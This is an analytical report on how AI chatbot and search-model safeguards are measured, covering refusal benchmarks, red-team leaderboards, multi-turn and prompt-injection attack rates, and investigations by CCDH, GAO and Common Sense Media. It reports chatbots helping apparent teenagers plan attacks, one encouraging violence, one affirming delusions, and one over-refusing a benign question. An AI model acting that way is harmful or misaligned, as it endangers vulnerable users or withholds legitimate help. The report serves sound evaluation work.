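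This is a much more demanding test than counting refusals, but OpenAI ran it on its own product and used the results to justify the release. Wallace and colleagues say that better data or tools might have produced a more dangerous model. They also point out that comparing each release with what is already available could miss a series of releases that each add only a little but together reach a dangerous level.

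Open models have since improved quickly. CAISI judged GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, to be about as capable in cybersecurity as Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released that February. In its evaluation of DeepSeek V4, CAISI estimated that the best American models lead the best Chinese ones by roughly eight months. A reassuring worst-case test from 2025 is therefore weak evidence about the open models of late 2026.

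### Removing dangerous knowledge instead

Besides training a model to refuse, a developer can keep dangerous material out of the original training text, so that the model contains less dangerous knowledge. In *Deep Ignorance*, a project by the research group EleutherAI and the UK's AI Security Institute, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) report that this filtering can build "tamper-resistant safeguards" into open-weight models. Someone who removes the refusals from a filtered model still has to teach it the missing material, which takes more data and expertise.

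OpenAI tried a milder version when it trained gpt-oss, roughly halving the amount of text from several biology datasets, but the results were less encouraging. Wallace and colleagues trained both gpt-oss and o4-mini, a model of similar general ability without that reduction, to stop refusing, and the two then did about equally well on biology. A model may learn a fact from only a few mentions, so the remaining text may have been enough. The result is therefore a reason to doubt partial reductions more than thorough filtering.

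Even thorough filtering of training data has two limits in search products. It works only against harms that depend on specialized knowledge. Stalking, harassment and fraud require little of it, and a useful model has to know what phones and bank accounts are. A search engine can also return the material that the developer filtered out. For a model with web access, filtering makes more sense as an addition to refusals and classifiers than as a replacement for them.

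### The case for open weights

Much of the evidence on search and safety exists only because some developers publish their weights. Zhan and colleagues could compare a model before and after search training because they had both versions. Rager and colleagues could find that censorship had returned in a compressed copy of R1 1776, and CAISI could run DeepSeek's models on its own servers. Outside researchers cannot examine OpenAI's or Anthropic's flagship models this closely, so a closed model's safeguards may have weaknesses that they never find.

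Open weights also have practical advantages. A bank can summarize confidential filings without sending them to an AI company, and a browser can run an assistant on the user's own device. Open models may also cost less. ADL describes these uses despite its doubts about open models.

Modifying a model can also improve it. R1 1776, whatever its other faults, is a version of DeepSeek-R1 that discusses Chinese politics. *RealSafe-R1* (2025) instead retrained DeepSeek-R1 models to refuse more harmful requests. In one of its showcase examples, the retrained model flatly refuses to answer a question about methods of execution. A student writing about the death penalty might well ask that question, so the retraining may also have caused some over-refusal.

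A company that hosts an open model can choose filters that suit its users. A tutoring service for children might block far more than the original developer would, while a hospital might need to allow frank questions about overdoses. DeepSeek recommends that companies offering R1 as a service add a risk control system like its own, but a host can also offer a model without any filters. CAISI warns that its results for GLM-5.2 might not match what users get through a particular company's API.

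## Benchmarks that compare refusals across developers

CAISI could compare DeepSeek's models with American ones because it sent them all the same requests. System cards rarely allow such comparisons, since each company picks its own prompts and graders. If OpenAI reports a lower rate of harmful answers than Anthropic, the reason could be a safer model or an easier test.

*HELM Safety* (Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) cites a review that counted 102 safety benchmarks published since 2018. As of March 2024, developers and researchers had used only 12 of them to evaluate leading models. The UK's AI Safety Institute had published results for five models without naming them, so readers couldn't use those results to compare developers. Kaiyom and colleagues responded by testing 24 models on the same five benchmarks.

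*Automated Safety Evaluations Across 20 Large Language Models* (2025) reports average safety scores on a common test, ranging from 86.2% for the best commercial model to 52.4% for the worst. Scores also varied by subject, so a model's average is a poor guide to how it handles any one kind of request. The study's author helped develop the testing software, Aymara AI, and presents the results as a reason to use such tools.

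When a benchmark uses the same questions and graders for every model, neither can explain a difference in refusal rates. The difference could still come from safety training, filters or instructions, depending on how the tester ran each model.

### The Artificial Analysis Safety Index

Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models, launched its Safety Index on December 1, 2026, with 56 models listed. *Toward a safer future* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) says the index measures how reliably models refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones.

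The index combines five evaluations. Four are versions of public tests: FORTRESS, CyberSecEval, Iris Safety and OR-Bench. Artificial Analysis wrote the fifth, AA-Safety-Adversarial, to check whether a model still refuses when a user tries common ways to get around a refusal.

FORTRESS comes from Scale AI, a company that supplies training data and evaluations. For the original version, Knight, Deshpande and colleagues (2025) had experts write 500 adversarial prompts, each with a short grading checklist. Scale AI's *Fortress* describes a larger set of more than 1,010 prompts, including private ones that developers can't train on. The prompts cover weapons, political violence and terrorism, and criminal and financial activity. Each harmful prompt has a harmless counterpart, so a model can't do well on both by refusing everything that mentions explosives.

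OR-Bench is mainly a test of over-refusal. One set of prompts sounds sensitive but is harmless, and the other is toxic.

Artificial Analysis limited the first version of the index to harms that nearly everyone condemns and that have no legitimate use. The index covers areas such as offensive hacking, self-harm, child safety, and chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons. Artificial Analysis left out bias, manipulation and ideological preference because the right answer is a matter of judgment, and data privacy because it depends heavily on context. It also postponed covering non-consensual sexual imagery and malicious tool calls.

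These choices make the scores easier to defend, since few people think a model should help build a nerve agent. But they leave out much of what might go wrong in a search product. For example, assembling a stranger's address and daily routine from public pages is mainly a privacy risk, and whether a model should help someone track a phone depends on whose phone it is. A model could score very well on the index and still handle both requests badly.

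The choice of harms also reflects the views of the companies involved. Artificial Analysis launched the index alongside a list of risks that it developed with NVIDIA and Microsoft. It says industry partners identified the harms that concerned them most. Supporters include Scale AI, Cisco, Hugging Face and Gray Swan. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are not on the published list of partners.

NVIDIA has a stake in the results. It makes the Nemotron family of open-weight models, and it used the same list of risks in Model Risk Bench, a set of tools for testing and retraining models, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA and Microsoft Develop New AI Risk Controls for Open Models* (2026). A company that helps define the risks can also train its models to do well on tests of them. That doesn't mean the index favors NVIDIA's models, and the index's testing rules are harder on open-weight models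 than on closed ones.

### Scoring refusal against over-refusal

The index scores each model with what Artificial Analysis calls a "refusal-weighted mean" of two rates: the share of harmful requests it refuses and the share of harmless requests it answers. The first rate counts for more because the harms are so serious.

An ordinary weighted average shows how this kind of score behaves:

score = w × refusal rate + (1 − w) × compliance rate

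Here w is the weight on refusing harmful requests. In an invented example, w is 0.7, Model A refuses every request, and Model B refuses 90% of harmful requests and answers 95% of harmless ones.

Model A: 0.7 × 100% + 0.3 × 0% = 70%

Model B: 0.7 × 90% + 0.3 × 95% = 91.5%

Model B ranks first by a wide margin, as it should. But if it refused only 55% of the harmful requests, its score would fall to 67%, below that of a useless model. The type of average also matters. A harmonic mean is zero whenever either rate is zero, so it would rank Model A last regardless of the weight.

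A combined score can also hide part of the damage from search training. In Zhan and colleagues' experiments, training Qwen-2.5-7B with PPO raised its harmful rate on StrongREJECT from 27.3% to 36.3%, but also lowered its over-refusal rate from 5.4% to 1.0%. If every safe answer counts as a refusal and w is again 0.7, the score before training is:

0.7 × 72.7% + 0.3 × 94.6% ≈ 79.3%

After training it is:

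0.7 × 63.7% + 0.3 × 99.0% ≈ 74.3%

A 9-point loss in safety lowers the score by 5 points, because the model gets credit for answering more harmless questions. That credit is reasonable in a general ranking, but anyone checking for lost refusals should look at the two rates separately. Artificial Analysis also publishes a chart of refusal rates alone. Scale AI's FORTRESS leaderboard ranks models by the risk in their answers and shows the over-refusal score separately, in parentheses.

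Graders also have to decide what counts as a refusal. Stanford AIMS Lab's *OR-Bench* describes released results for 26 models, graded by software that looked for typical refusal phrases. If a model answered a toxic prompt without one of those phrases, the software marked the answer unsafe. This could penalize safe completions, much as ADL's formula did. Scale AI instead gives a panel of LLM judges a checklist written for each prompt, which costs more but lets them grade the content of the answer.

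Some older tests are saturated, meaning that top models score too close to the maximum to be told apart. XSTest, which pairs harmless prompts that sound dangerous with unsafe lookalikes, is one example. Stanford AIMS Lab's *XSTest* covers 81 models on 450 prompts and lists the test as saturated. Those runs used no system prompt, and Anthropic's own tests show that a system prompt can change a model's results substantially.

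### Testing with or without classifiers

Artificial Analysis tests closed models through their developers' own services, with whatever filters the developers apply there. It runs open-weight models locally, without safety classifiers. These setups are meant to simulate what a motivated user could do with each model. Someone seeking harmful help can download an open-weight model and run it without filters, but can't do that with Claude or GPT-6 Astra.

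For judging the risk of misuse, this is a sensible rule. For judging safety training, it isn't a fair comparison. Suppose a closed model and an open one have equally good training, and each would refuse 80 out of 100 harmful requests. The closed model's developer adds a classifier that blocks 15 of the other 20:

closed model: (80 + 15) ÷ 100 = 95%

open model: 80 ÷ 100 = 80%

The 15-point gap comes entirely from the classifier. A company that hosted the open model behind an equally good one could offer its customers the same protection, but the index would still show 80%. (The advantage can also be much smaller, as it was with GPT-5.6 Sol's cybersecurity filters.)

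Artificial Analysis also checks whether a refusal came from the service or from the model. This is useful because two closed models with the same total number of refusals can depend on their services to very different degrees. If a filter failed, a model that refuses 90 out of 100 requests while its service blocks 5 more would keep much more of its protection than one that refuses 50 while its service blocks 45.

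Even this split doesn't give the refusal rate of the model without the filter, because the model never answers the requests that the filter blocks first. Suppose the filter blocks 60 of 100 requests and the model refuses 35 of the remaining 40. The model refused 87.5% of the requests that reached it, but it might have refused all of the other 60, or very few. Only the developer can turn off the filter and find out.

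Outsiders can study safety training more easily in open-weight models, because results from running them locally come closer to measuring that training alone. A difference between two open-weight models on the index is therefore better evidence about training than a difference between an open-weight model and a closed one.

### AILuminate

According to the OECD's *AILuminate benchmark v1.0*, testers can apply AILuminate, a benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, either to a bare model or to a complete system with filters and other safeguards. In principle, they could test the same model both ways and measure how much the safeguards change the results.

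AILuminate gives each system one of five grades, overall and for each kind of hazard. MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* explains that the grades are relative, and that a good grade means a system presents no more risk than a reference group of accessible models, which must have open weights and fewer than 15 billion parameters. This isn't a very demanding standard for a frontier assistant, because the reference models are fairly small.

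Five grades are easy for a buyer to read, but they are so coarse that a model's grade might not change if search training made it somewhat more willing to give harmful answers. MLCommons also warns of substantial uncertainty, because the result depends on which prompts it sampled, its automated graders make mistakes, and a system can answer the same prompt differently each time. The benchmark uses artificial prompts, sent one at a time, so the grades don't cover longer conversations.

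MLCommons has also released a draft jailbreak benchmark that measures how much less safe a system is under attack than in normal use. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey of the field, reports that frontier models did worse on AILuminate under adversarial testing than under ordinary conditions.

The draft benchmark compares each system with its own baseline, so it can distinguish a model whose safeguards were already weak from one whose safeguards weaken only under pressure.

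### Where the rankings agree

Several other groups tested frontier models under the same conditions in 2026. They mostly found Anthropic's and OpenAI's models harder to misuse than xAI's, while results for Google's models varied a lot.

FAR.AI, a safety research organization, estimated what it would cost an attacker to reliably get each of four models to help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that the safeguards of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol held, while those of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each failed for under $300. Cost is a helpful measure because almost any safeguard might fail eventually, but a high price still deters most people.

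Cisco, which sells networking and security products, tested 15 closed models from five developers, first with single prompts and then with longer conversations in which the attacker could adapt. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026) gives the share of attacks that succeeded:

| Model | Single prompts | Longer conversations |
|---|---|---|
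| Claude models | Low single digits | 11% to 16% |
| GPT-5.4 | Low single digits | Nearly 25% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | About 18% | 73% |
| Amazon Nova 2 Lite | Relatively high | About 8% |

Grok 4.1 Fast did worst in longer conversations, at 88% with its reasoning mode off. Turning reasoning on cut that roughly in half, so the same model's results can vary widely depending on a setting that many users never change.

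Cisco's results match the split FAR.AI found between the four big developers, though the two groups tested different versions of the models. Surprisingly, Nova 2 Lite did best of all in conversation, although it looked fairly weak on single prompts. More than half of the 15 models had a gap of at least 15 points between the two tests. A model can therefore rank much higher or lower in longer conversations than it does on single prompts.

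Anthropic made a similar criticism in a paper dated November 13, 2026. According to Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*, the company argued that single-prompt tests and refusal rates may not show how models behave in real situations. Claude models had the best single-prompt results in Cisco's study, so Anthropic was criticizing a kind of test on which its own models do well.

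Gray Swan (2026), the security company that also tested Fable's safeguards, launched its public *Frontier Hazard Tracker* on the same day as the Safety Index. It says it pays for the public tests itself and controls what it publishes, although it also does private evaluations for AI companies. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports the chance that a single attempt gets past a model's safeguards against chemical or biological misuse. For chemical misuse, the chance was 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Gemini 4 Neon, both from November 2026.

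Both figures look small, but an attacker can keep trying. If every attempt had the same chance of success and didn't depend on earlier ones, the chance of at least one success in 15 attempts would be:

GPT-6.2 Astra: 1 − 0.986¹⁵ ≈ 19%

Gemini 4 Neon: 1 − 0.943¹⁵ ≈ 59%

These are only illustrations, because real attempts aren't independent and a developer may suspend an account after the first few. They fit Gray Swan's finding, reported in iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, that these safeguards weaken under sustained pressure.

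The order changes again for prompt injection, where Google did best. Within 15 attacks, hidden instructions took control of Gemini 4 Argon 2.3% of the time and NVIDIA's open-weight Nemotron 3.5 Super VL 94.3% of the time. Resisting prompt injection is a different skill from refusing a harmful user, so Google's lead here doesn't contradict FAR.AI's result. The changing order is a reason to distrust any single safety ranking, including averages such as the dashboard described in CAIS's *AI Safety Newsletter #66*, which combines six tests of risky behavior into one number.

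These trackers are also less independent of one another than they seem. Gray Swan, Cisco and Scale AI all supported the launch of the Safety Index, and Gray Swan developed 12 of the index's 17 benchmarks with NVIDIA. Agreement between FAR.AI and Cisco is somewhat stronger evidence, because FAR.AI isn't among the index's listed partners and measured something different.

### What a score for Sonar would show

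Neither FAR.AI nor Cisco tested a model from Perplexity, so their results are not direct evidence about Sonar. They show that safeguards can differ greatly even among closed models from large, well-funded developers, which makes "the protections of a frontier system" a vague standard. A search-tuned model with weaker safeguards than Claude might still have stronger ones than Grok 4.1 Fast.

Adding Sonar to the Safety Index wouldn't show whether search training weakened its refusals. Perplexity sells access to Sonar without publishing its weights, so under the index's rules Artificial Analysis would test it through Perplexity's service, with any filters in place. The firm would run Llama 3.3 70B, the model behind the February 2025 version of Sonar, locally and without classifiers. If the two got the same score, Sonar might have kept all of its refusals, or it might have lost some while a filter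 blocked those requests instead.

Zico Kolter, Gray Swan's co-founder, told reporters that a company hosting an open-weight model itself would want to know that the model has "reasonable alignment built in". A search company that fine-tunes such a model needs to know this about both the model it downloads and the model it has after training.

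## Tests of consumer chatbots by outside investigators

Benchmark testers usually reach a model through an API or run it on their own computers. Investigators can instead use an app or a website, as most people do. They then test every layer of safeguards at once, but they can't see which layer produced an answer. Two investigations of this kind appeared in 2026. The first measured how often ten chatbots helped a teenager who seemed to be planning violence. The second tested whether determined investigators could get attack plans from four leading chatbots.

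### Ten chatbots and a teenager planning violence

The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH) is a nonprofit that investigates technology companies and campaigns for tighter regulation. CCDH and CNN ran the first investigation together, and CCDH published the results in March 2026 as *Killer Apps*. The testers posed as 13-year-old boys in the United States and Ireland. Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds* lists the ten chatbots tested: ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Copilot, Meta AI, DeepSeek, Perplexity, Snapchat's My AI, Character.AI and Replika. The 18 scenarios included school attacks, assassinations of politicians and bombings of synagogues.

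The testers included warning signs in their prompts before asking about targets and weapons. According to ASIS International, an association of security professionals, these signs included racist cues, antisemitic ideas and the slang of misogynist online groups. Mediafax's *8 din 10 chatboturi AI oferă informații despre atentate și asasinate* describes a DeepSeek conversation in which the user asked about past political assassinations and the address of a politician's office, then about choosing a gun. DeepSeek's answer included the words "Happy (and safe) shooting!"

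AI CERTs puts the total at 720 responses, or about 72 for each product. ASIS International gives the figures for Perplexity and Meta AI, Harici's *AI chatbots including ChatGPT and DeepSeek helped users plan violent attacks* gives the one for ChatGPT, and HuffPost Greece's *8 στα 10 Chatbots Τεχνητής Νοημοσύνης έχουν την τάση να βοηθούν* gives the refusal rates for My AI and Claude:

| Product | Result | Approximate number of responses out of 72 |
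|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | Assisted in 100% | 72 |
| Meta AI | Assisted in 97% | 70 |
| ChatGPT | Assisted in 61% | 44 |
| Snapchat My AI | Refused in 54% | 39 |
| Claude | Refused in 68% | 49 |

The other five products, including Gemini, each assisted in more than half of their responses, so two of the three best-known frontier assistants usually helped. Perplexity did worse than ChatGPT, whose own result is a poor standard of safety.

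### What counted as assistance

CCDH counted help with choosing targets and weapons as assistance. According to Better Internet for Kids (2026), an EU-hosted website, this help included maps and layouts of schools and political offices. Newser's *Chatbots Thought They Were Teens, Encouraged Violence* (2026) also mentions office addresses. Many of these facts are public, so an answer could count as assistance even if it contained nothing secret or technical.

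Counting such answers is reasonable because the user had already given signs of violent intent. According to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test*, OpenAI has a similar rule that its models should refuse when the context shows illicit intent, even if they could properly give the same information in another context.

An assistance rate doesn't measure how dangerous the answers were, so Perplexity's 100% doesn't mean that it produced 72 workable attack plans. An office address and detailed advice on weapons can each count as one case of assistance, although the advice may be much more useful to an attacker.

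This way of counting may also penalize search products, because finding addresses and maps is a large part of what they do, while a chatbot that answers without searching may not know the address. A tester could separate a lack of caution from skill at finding places by asking for the same address with and without the violent context. A product with effective safeguards would provide the address only when the violent context was absent.

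### Refusing, discouraging and encouraging

CCDH scored discouragement separately. According to Briefly's *8 in 10 AI Chatbots Likely to Help Plan Attacks, Hate Crimes*, the chatbot had to recognize the violent intent and warn the user about safety, morality or the law. A flat refusal wouldn't qualify, and a chatbot could discourage an attack while still answering part of the question.

According to ASIS International, Claude discouraged the user in 76% of its responses and refused in 68%. If both percentages cover all 72 responses, Claude discouraged violence in about 55 and refused in about 49, so at least six responses discouraged violence without being counted as refusals. In one exchange, when a user asked where to buy a gun in Virginia, Claude declined to answer, pointed out a worrying pattern in the conversation, and suggested crisis lines.

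No other product discouraged users consistently. ChatGPT and DeepSeek did so occasionally, according to Collecting My Thoughts' *Summary of a report on 10 chatbots to assist in violent crimes*, a blog post that reproduces parts of CCDH's summary. Character.AI was the only product that explicitly encouraged violence, which it did in seven cases, or about a tenth of its responses. Perplexity had the highest assistance rate, but encouragement may be worse than being given an address for a teenager who is already angry.

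### What 72 responses can support

Perplexity never refused, but its true assistance rate on similar requests could still be a little below 100%. If it normally helped 96% of the time, and each response were independent of the others, the chance of 72 assisting responses in a row would be:

0.96⁷² ≈ 5%

This result would be unlikely if the true rate were much below 96%. The two-response gap between Perplexity and Meta AI is too small to show that one was safer than the other.

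The responses weren't independent, though. With 72 responses to 18 scenarios, each product gave about four responses per scenario. A product that helps with one question about a school attack will probably help with the next one too. In the extreme case, where all four responses to a scenario always agree, the test has only 18 independent results. A true rate of 85% would then produce a perfect run about as often:

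0.85¹⁸ ≈ 5%

There may have been even fewer independent results. Engadget counts 18 scenarios, but AI CERTs describes nine with two prompts each, so some of the 18 may have been close variants of others. With nine independent results, the corresponding rate falls to 72%, since 0.72⁹ is also about 5%.

Even under this very cautious assumption, Perplexity probably helped with most requests of this kind. But the calculation applies only to requests like CCDH's, so it doesn't show how Perplexity would answer questions about fraud or drugs, or how often it helps across all harmful requests.

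The results are also about a year old. Testing began on November 5, 2025, according to SOFX's *Eight of Ten AI Chatbots Assisted Teen Users Planning Violent Attacks* (2026), and ended that December. OpenAI has since announced a separate version of ChatGPT for teenagers, so the 61% figure may no longer apply to a 13-year-old user. Even so, in October 2026 Tech Against Terrorism found that three in five AI models failed its terrorism safety test, according to CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations*.

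The percentages are for products, and the model behind a product such as Perplexity can vary with the account and the search. Readers therefore can't attribute a result for "Perplexity" or "ChatGPT" to a particular model without knowing which model answered and what kind of account the tester used.

### My AI and ChatGPT

Comparing My AI with ChatGPT could help separate the effect of a model from that of the product built around it. Snap launched My AI in 2023 using OpenAI's technology and later added Google's Gemini models. If an OpenAI model answered CCDH's questions in My AI, the two products may have given different answers while using closely related models.

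Snapchat's My AI refused in about 39 of its 72 responses, so it assisted in at most 33, or 46%. ChatGPT assisted in 61%. Snap's instructions or filters could explain a gap of that size. Anthropic found a much larger relative difference when it tested one Claude model with and without the system prompt from the Claude consumer app.

The gap could also be due to chance. If all the responses were independent, its 95% margin of error would be:

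1.96 × √(0.61 × 0.39 ÷ 72 + 0.46 × 0.54 ÷ 72) ≈ 16 percentage points

This is slightly more than the 15-point gap. Related responses would probably widen the margin, but giving both products the same scenarios would make the comparison more precise.

It isn't clear which models My AI used during the test. If it used Gemini, its differences from ChatGPT could reflect differences between Google's and OpenAI's training as well as Snap's safeguards, so the result is weak evidence about the effect of those safeguards. It does show that a company can offer a fairly cautious chatbot without being a leading AI developer.

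### Is the risk preventable?

CCDH's chief executive, Imran Ahmed, called the risk "entirely preventable" and said that companies lacked the will to put safety ahead of speed and profit. The best evidence for his view is that Claude refused most of the same kinds of requests. Meta said it had strong protections and had taken immediate steps to fix the problem, according to TAG24's *Happy (and safe) shooting!*. A new test would be needed to show whether the fix worked.

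Claude's results support a narrower claim than Ahmed's. Companies can make a chatbot refuse far more often than Perplexity or Meta AI did. But Claude didn't refuse in about 23 of 72 responses, so even the best product in the test left much of the risk. Stricter safeguards might also turn away a student who needs a politician's address for a class project. A company can make such refusals less common by teaching the model to use the context, as Claude did in the Virginia conversation.

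### The US government's covert tests

CCDH's testers made their violent intentions fairly easy to notice. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal programs for the US Congress, instead tried to defeat the safeguards. In spring 2026, its investigators secretly tested Claude, Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini, then the four most-used platforms. GAO dated its report October 16 and released it on November 18.

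GAO's *Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans* (2026) describes two scenarios. In one, the attacker wanted to kill or injure many people with a bomb, and in the other, to damage the economy by attacking the power grid. GAO randomly assigned two platforms to each scenario. Every platform's safeguards intervened at some point, but the investigators got past them and obtained information they could use to plan an attack in less than 12 hours on each platform.

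GAO withheld its prompts and methods, and called the platforms A, B, C and D so that readers couldn't match the results to the products. It used research, surveillance and interviews with experts to check the information.

IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* reports that some maps in the plans were wrong, some responses overlooked physical barriers, and one proposed date didn't match a scheduled event. GAO didn't test every instruction, and it changed some of its checks for safety reasons. It concluded that the plans were "largely viable", but didn't claim that a real attack would succeed.

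To produce the plans, the investigators combined the platforms' responses with outside sources and their own experience, according to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing*. A real attacker might work similarly, but this mix of sources makes it harder to tell how much the chatbots contributed.

### Why GAO's results can't rank the platforms

Each platform faced only one of the two scenarios. If one platform gave better information about the grid than another did about a bomb, its safeguards might be weaker, or its scenario might have been easier. Random assignment keeps investigators from giving a difficult scenario to a platform they favor, but with only two platforms per scenario, it can't even out differences between the platforms.

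To compare the platforms directly, investigators would have to test every platform on both scenarios, with similar effort and many repetitions. They would also have to limit how much their experience with one platform helped them test the next. GAO agreed with Anthropic that the tests captured a single point in time, involved too few trials for statistical significance, and didn't support comparisons between platforms. Publishing the platform names behind the letters wouldn't solve these problems.

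The type of account may also have affected the results. FedScoop reports that GAO used paid US accounts. SpaceXAI, which runs Grok, said it applies different moderation policies to different users and considers such accounts less risky than free or foreign ones. A free account might therefore have faced stricter safeguards on Grok.

### What the companies said

All four companies said they had improved their safeguards since the tests, and Google pointed out that GAO had tested earlier models. Homeland Security News Wire's *A Weak First Lock* identifies the tested versions as Claude 4, Grok 4, the GPT-5 series and Gemini 3 Flash.

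Anthropic mainly objected that GAO had no comparison group working without AI. Such a group would show the *uplift*, meaning how much more an attacker can achieve with a chatbot than with other sources, such as a search engine. How much the chatbots added depends on whether investigators with only a search engine would need 12 hours or several weeks to make an equally good plan. GAO agreed that a comparison would be useful but said measuring any gain in speed was outside the scope of its work.

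Anthropic also wanted to reproduce the results. In a letter quoted in Scripps News' *Generative AI can plan attacks, according to government report*, the company asked GAO for more detail that might help it strengthen its safeguards. GAO's secrecy protects the public but makes the findings harder for others to check.

OpenAI complained that GAO didn't consistently separate ChatGPT's contributions from those of the investigators and outside sources. GAO replied that its methodology gave more detail and that ChatGPT had ultimately provided information someone could use in an attack.

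OpenAI then gave a newer model, GPT-6 Astra, the requests that had produced 325 responses. Astra generally refused more often and offered safer alternatives. OpenAI judged that three of the original responses violated its policies and said Astra refused the requests that had led to them.

This is some evidence of improvement, but no outside group verified it. The replay was also an easier test for Astra than GAO's was for the older model, because GAO's investigators could change their approach after a refusal, while OpenAI reused requests written for a different model. An investigator might have found a way around Astra's refusals.

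### Safeguards that act too late

After GAO finished testing and its investigators had already read the information, one company suspended an investigator's account and two others removed parts of the chat histories. GAO couldn't tell whether the removals were safeguards or errors.

Monitoring can prevent an attack if a company tells the police in time. In June 2025, OpenAI banned an account over signs of violent activity but didn't report it to the police, because it saw no evidence of an imminent attack. Eight months later, the account's user allegedly killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, Canada. CCDH cites the case as an example of a company failing to fully use a safeguard. A test that scores only a chatbot's answers doesn't measure how well the company would handle such a warning.

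### Ordinary use and determined effort

Claude refused most of CCDH's requests, but GAO eventually got usable information from it. These results can look contradictory because the two investigations measured different things.

| | CCDH and CNN | GAO |
|---|---|---|
| Products | Ten chatbots | Four of the most-used chatbots |
| Approach | Asked for help after showing signs of violent intent | Tried to defeat the safeguards |
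| Scenarios per product | About 18 | One |
| Main measure | How often the product assisted | Whether the investigators could get usable information |
| Main result | Eight products assisted more than half the time | All four gave usable information within 12 hours |

GAO's investigators could keep trying, and Gray Swan had likewise found that safeguards weaken under sustained pressure. According to GAO's Kevin Walsh, one company reviewed more than 300 of GAO's prompts and said that about a third got harmless answers, a third got refusals, and the rest got redirections to something less harmful. The investigators still got what they wanted. If a chatbot gave a harmful answer to only 1% of requests, and each request were independent, the chance of at least one harmful answer in 300 would be:

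1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%

OpenAI's review fits this pattern. OpenAI judged that three of 325 responses violated its policies, a rate of about 0.9%. That might be a very good score on a benchmark, but an attacker may need only a few answers.

A chatbot that reliably refuses dangerous requests in ordinary use can prevent some harm, even if it can't stop someone willing to spend 12 hours getting past its safeguards. A teenager acting on an impulse may give up after one refusal, or call a crisis line if the chatbot suggests one.

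Tests of ordinary use are also better at detecting whether search training has made a model refuse less often. If determined investigators can get past the safeguards of almost every model, they will learn little about whether one model's safeguards have become slightly weaker. Zhan and colleagues had this problem with their disguised requests.

GAO didn't test Perplexity, so its results can't show how a search-tuned model compares with the four frontier assistants. In CCDH's tests, Perplexity had the worst result of the ten chatbots. Whether Sonar explains that result depends on which model answered and how it behaves with other safeguards around it.

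## Tests of AI search products

Perplexity did worst in CCDH's test of ten chatbots, but that test covered only planned violence. Two other investigations looked at Perplexity as a search product. Common Sense Media tested how it responds to a 15-year-old, using more prompts about mental health than about any other subject. Security researchers tested whether Perplexity and six competitors pass on malicious links from the web. Neither group set out to study search training, but both compared versions of Perplexity, which gives some evidence about whether Sonar causes Perplexity's failures.

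### A teenager's account on Perplexity

Common Sense Media ran 1,222 searches between May 11 and August 11, 2026, some of them as part of longer conversations. Its testers signed up through Perplexity's phone app, gave their age as 15, and continued in a web browser. Nearly all the tests used paid accounts. The largest of the eight test plans covered mental health and had 533 prompts. Others covered homework, recent news, bias and synthetic media (such as deepfakes).

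The testers mostly reused prompts from their assessment of Google Search, or wrote close equivalents, to compare the two. Google has two AI search features. AI Overview writes a summary above the ordinary results, and AI Mode lets the user have a conversation. The Google tests involved more than 2,500 searches between May 16 and July 1, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Google's AI search puts kids at risk* (2026).

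Common Sense Media gave Perplexity its lowest rating, "Unacceptable Risk", which it had also given Google in July. Perplexity failed four of the five "Red Line" tests, which cover harms that could be extreme or irreversible for a child. The four were suicide and self-harm, eating disorders, impaired reality (such as psychosis), and sexual exploitation and synthetic media. The fifth was apparently substance use. Common Sense Media doesn't average its scores, because a good score for accuracy shouldn't make up for a dangerous answer to a suicidal teenager. It gave Perplexity a slightly better rating in 2024, but says the change is mainly due to broader testing, so the lower rating isn't evidence that Perplexity has become less safe.

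Common Sense Media's *Google Search* (2026) discloses that the institute that runs these assessments is partly funded by companies whose products it tests. These funders include OpenAI and Anthropic, which compete with both Google and Perplexity. The institute says it has full editorial independence. It rated OpenAI's ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk, so it doesn't seem to be lenient with its funders.

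Google told the Los Angeles Times that the tests used a narrow set of queries that don't reflect how people search. That objection also applies to the Perplexity tests, since many of the prompts were the same. It is a good reason not to treat the percentages as rates for ordinary use, but it matters less when comparing the two products. Perplexity did not respond to a draft the institute sent it.

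### Recognizing a crisis and responding to it

The testers had 114 prompts that called for a crisis response, on subjects from depression to psychosis. This table shows how often each product gave the user a crisis line or told them to get medical help:

| Product | Gave any crisis line or medical referral |
|---|---|
| Google AI Overview | 58% |
| Google AI Mode | 77% |
| Perplexity, default chat | 94% |
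| Perplexity, Health mode | 97% |

Perplexity's default chat gave a referral for about 107 prompts and AI Mode for about 88, a gap that chance is unlikely to explain. So on this measure, Perplexity clearly beat a search product from one of the leading AI developers, although it just missed the institute's threshold of 95%.

The measure is fairly easy to satisfy, though, because it counts general advice to see a medical professional. Common Sense Media also counted how often default chat gave a crisis line. Default chat gave one for 90% of prompts about substance use, 50% about suicide and self-harm, 23% about eating disorders, and 16% about impaired reality. The only hotline it gave specifically for eating disorders had been out of service since 2023.

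ChatGPT has the same weakness. The institute tested it on 201 prompts that called for a crisis response, according to Engadget's *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*. It gave a hotline for 33% of them, and the newer teen version did so for only 23%. Perplexity was tested on different prompts, so these figures can't show which is better. But they do show that a chatbot can often fail to give a crisis line without having gone through Perplexity's search training.

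The institute's standard for psychosis and mania was that an answer should push the user toward an urgent, in-person psychiatric evaluation, because a hotline is not enough. For psychosis, default chat fully met this standard in 28% of situations, partly met it in 22%, and failed in 50%. It affirmed the delusion in 22% of situations, more often when the delusion was pleasant or grandiose than when it was frightening.

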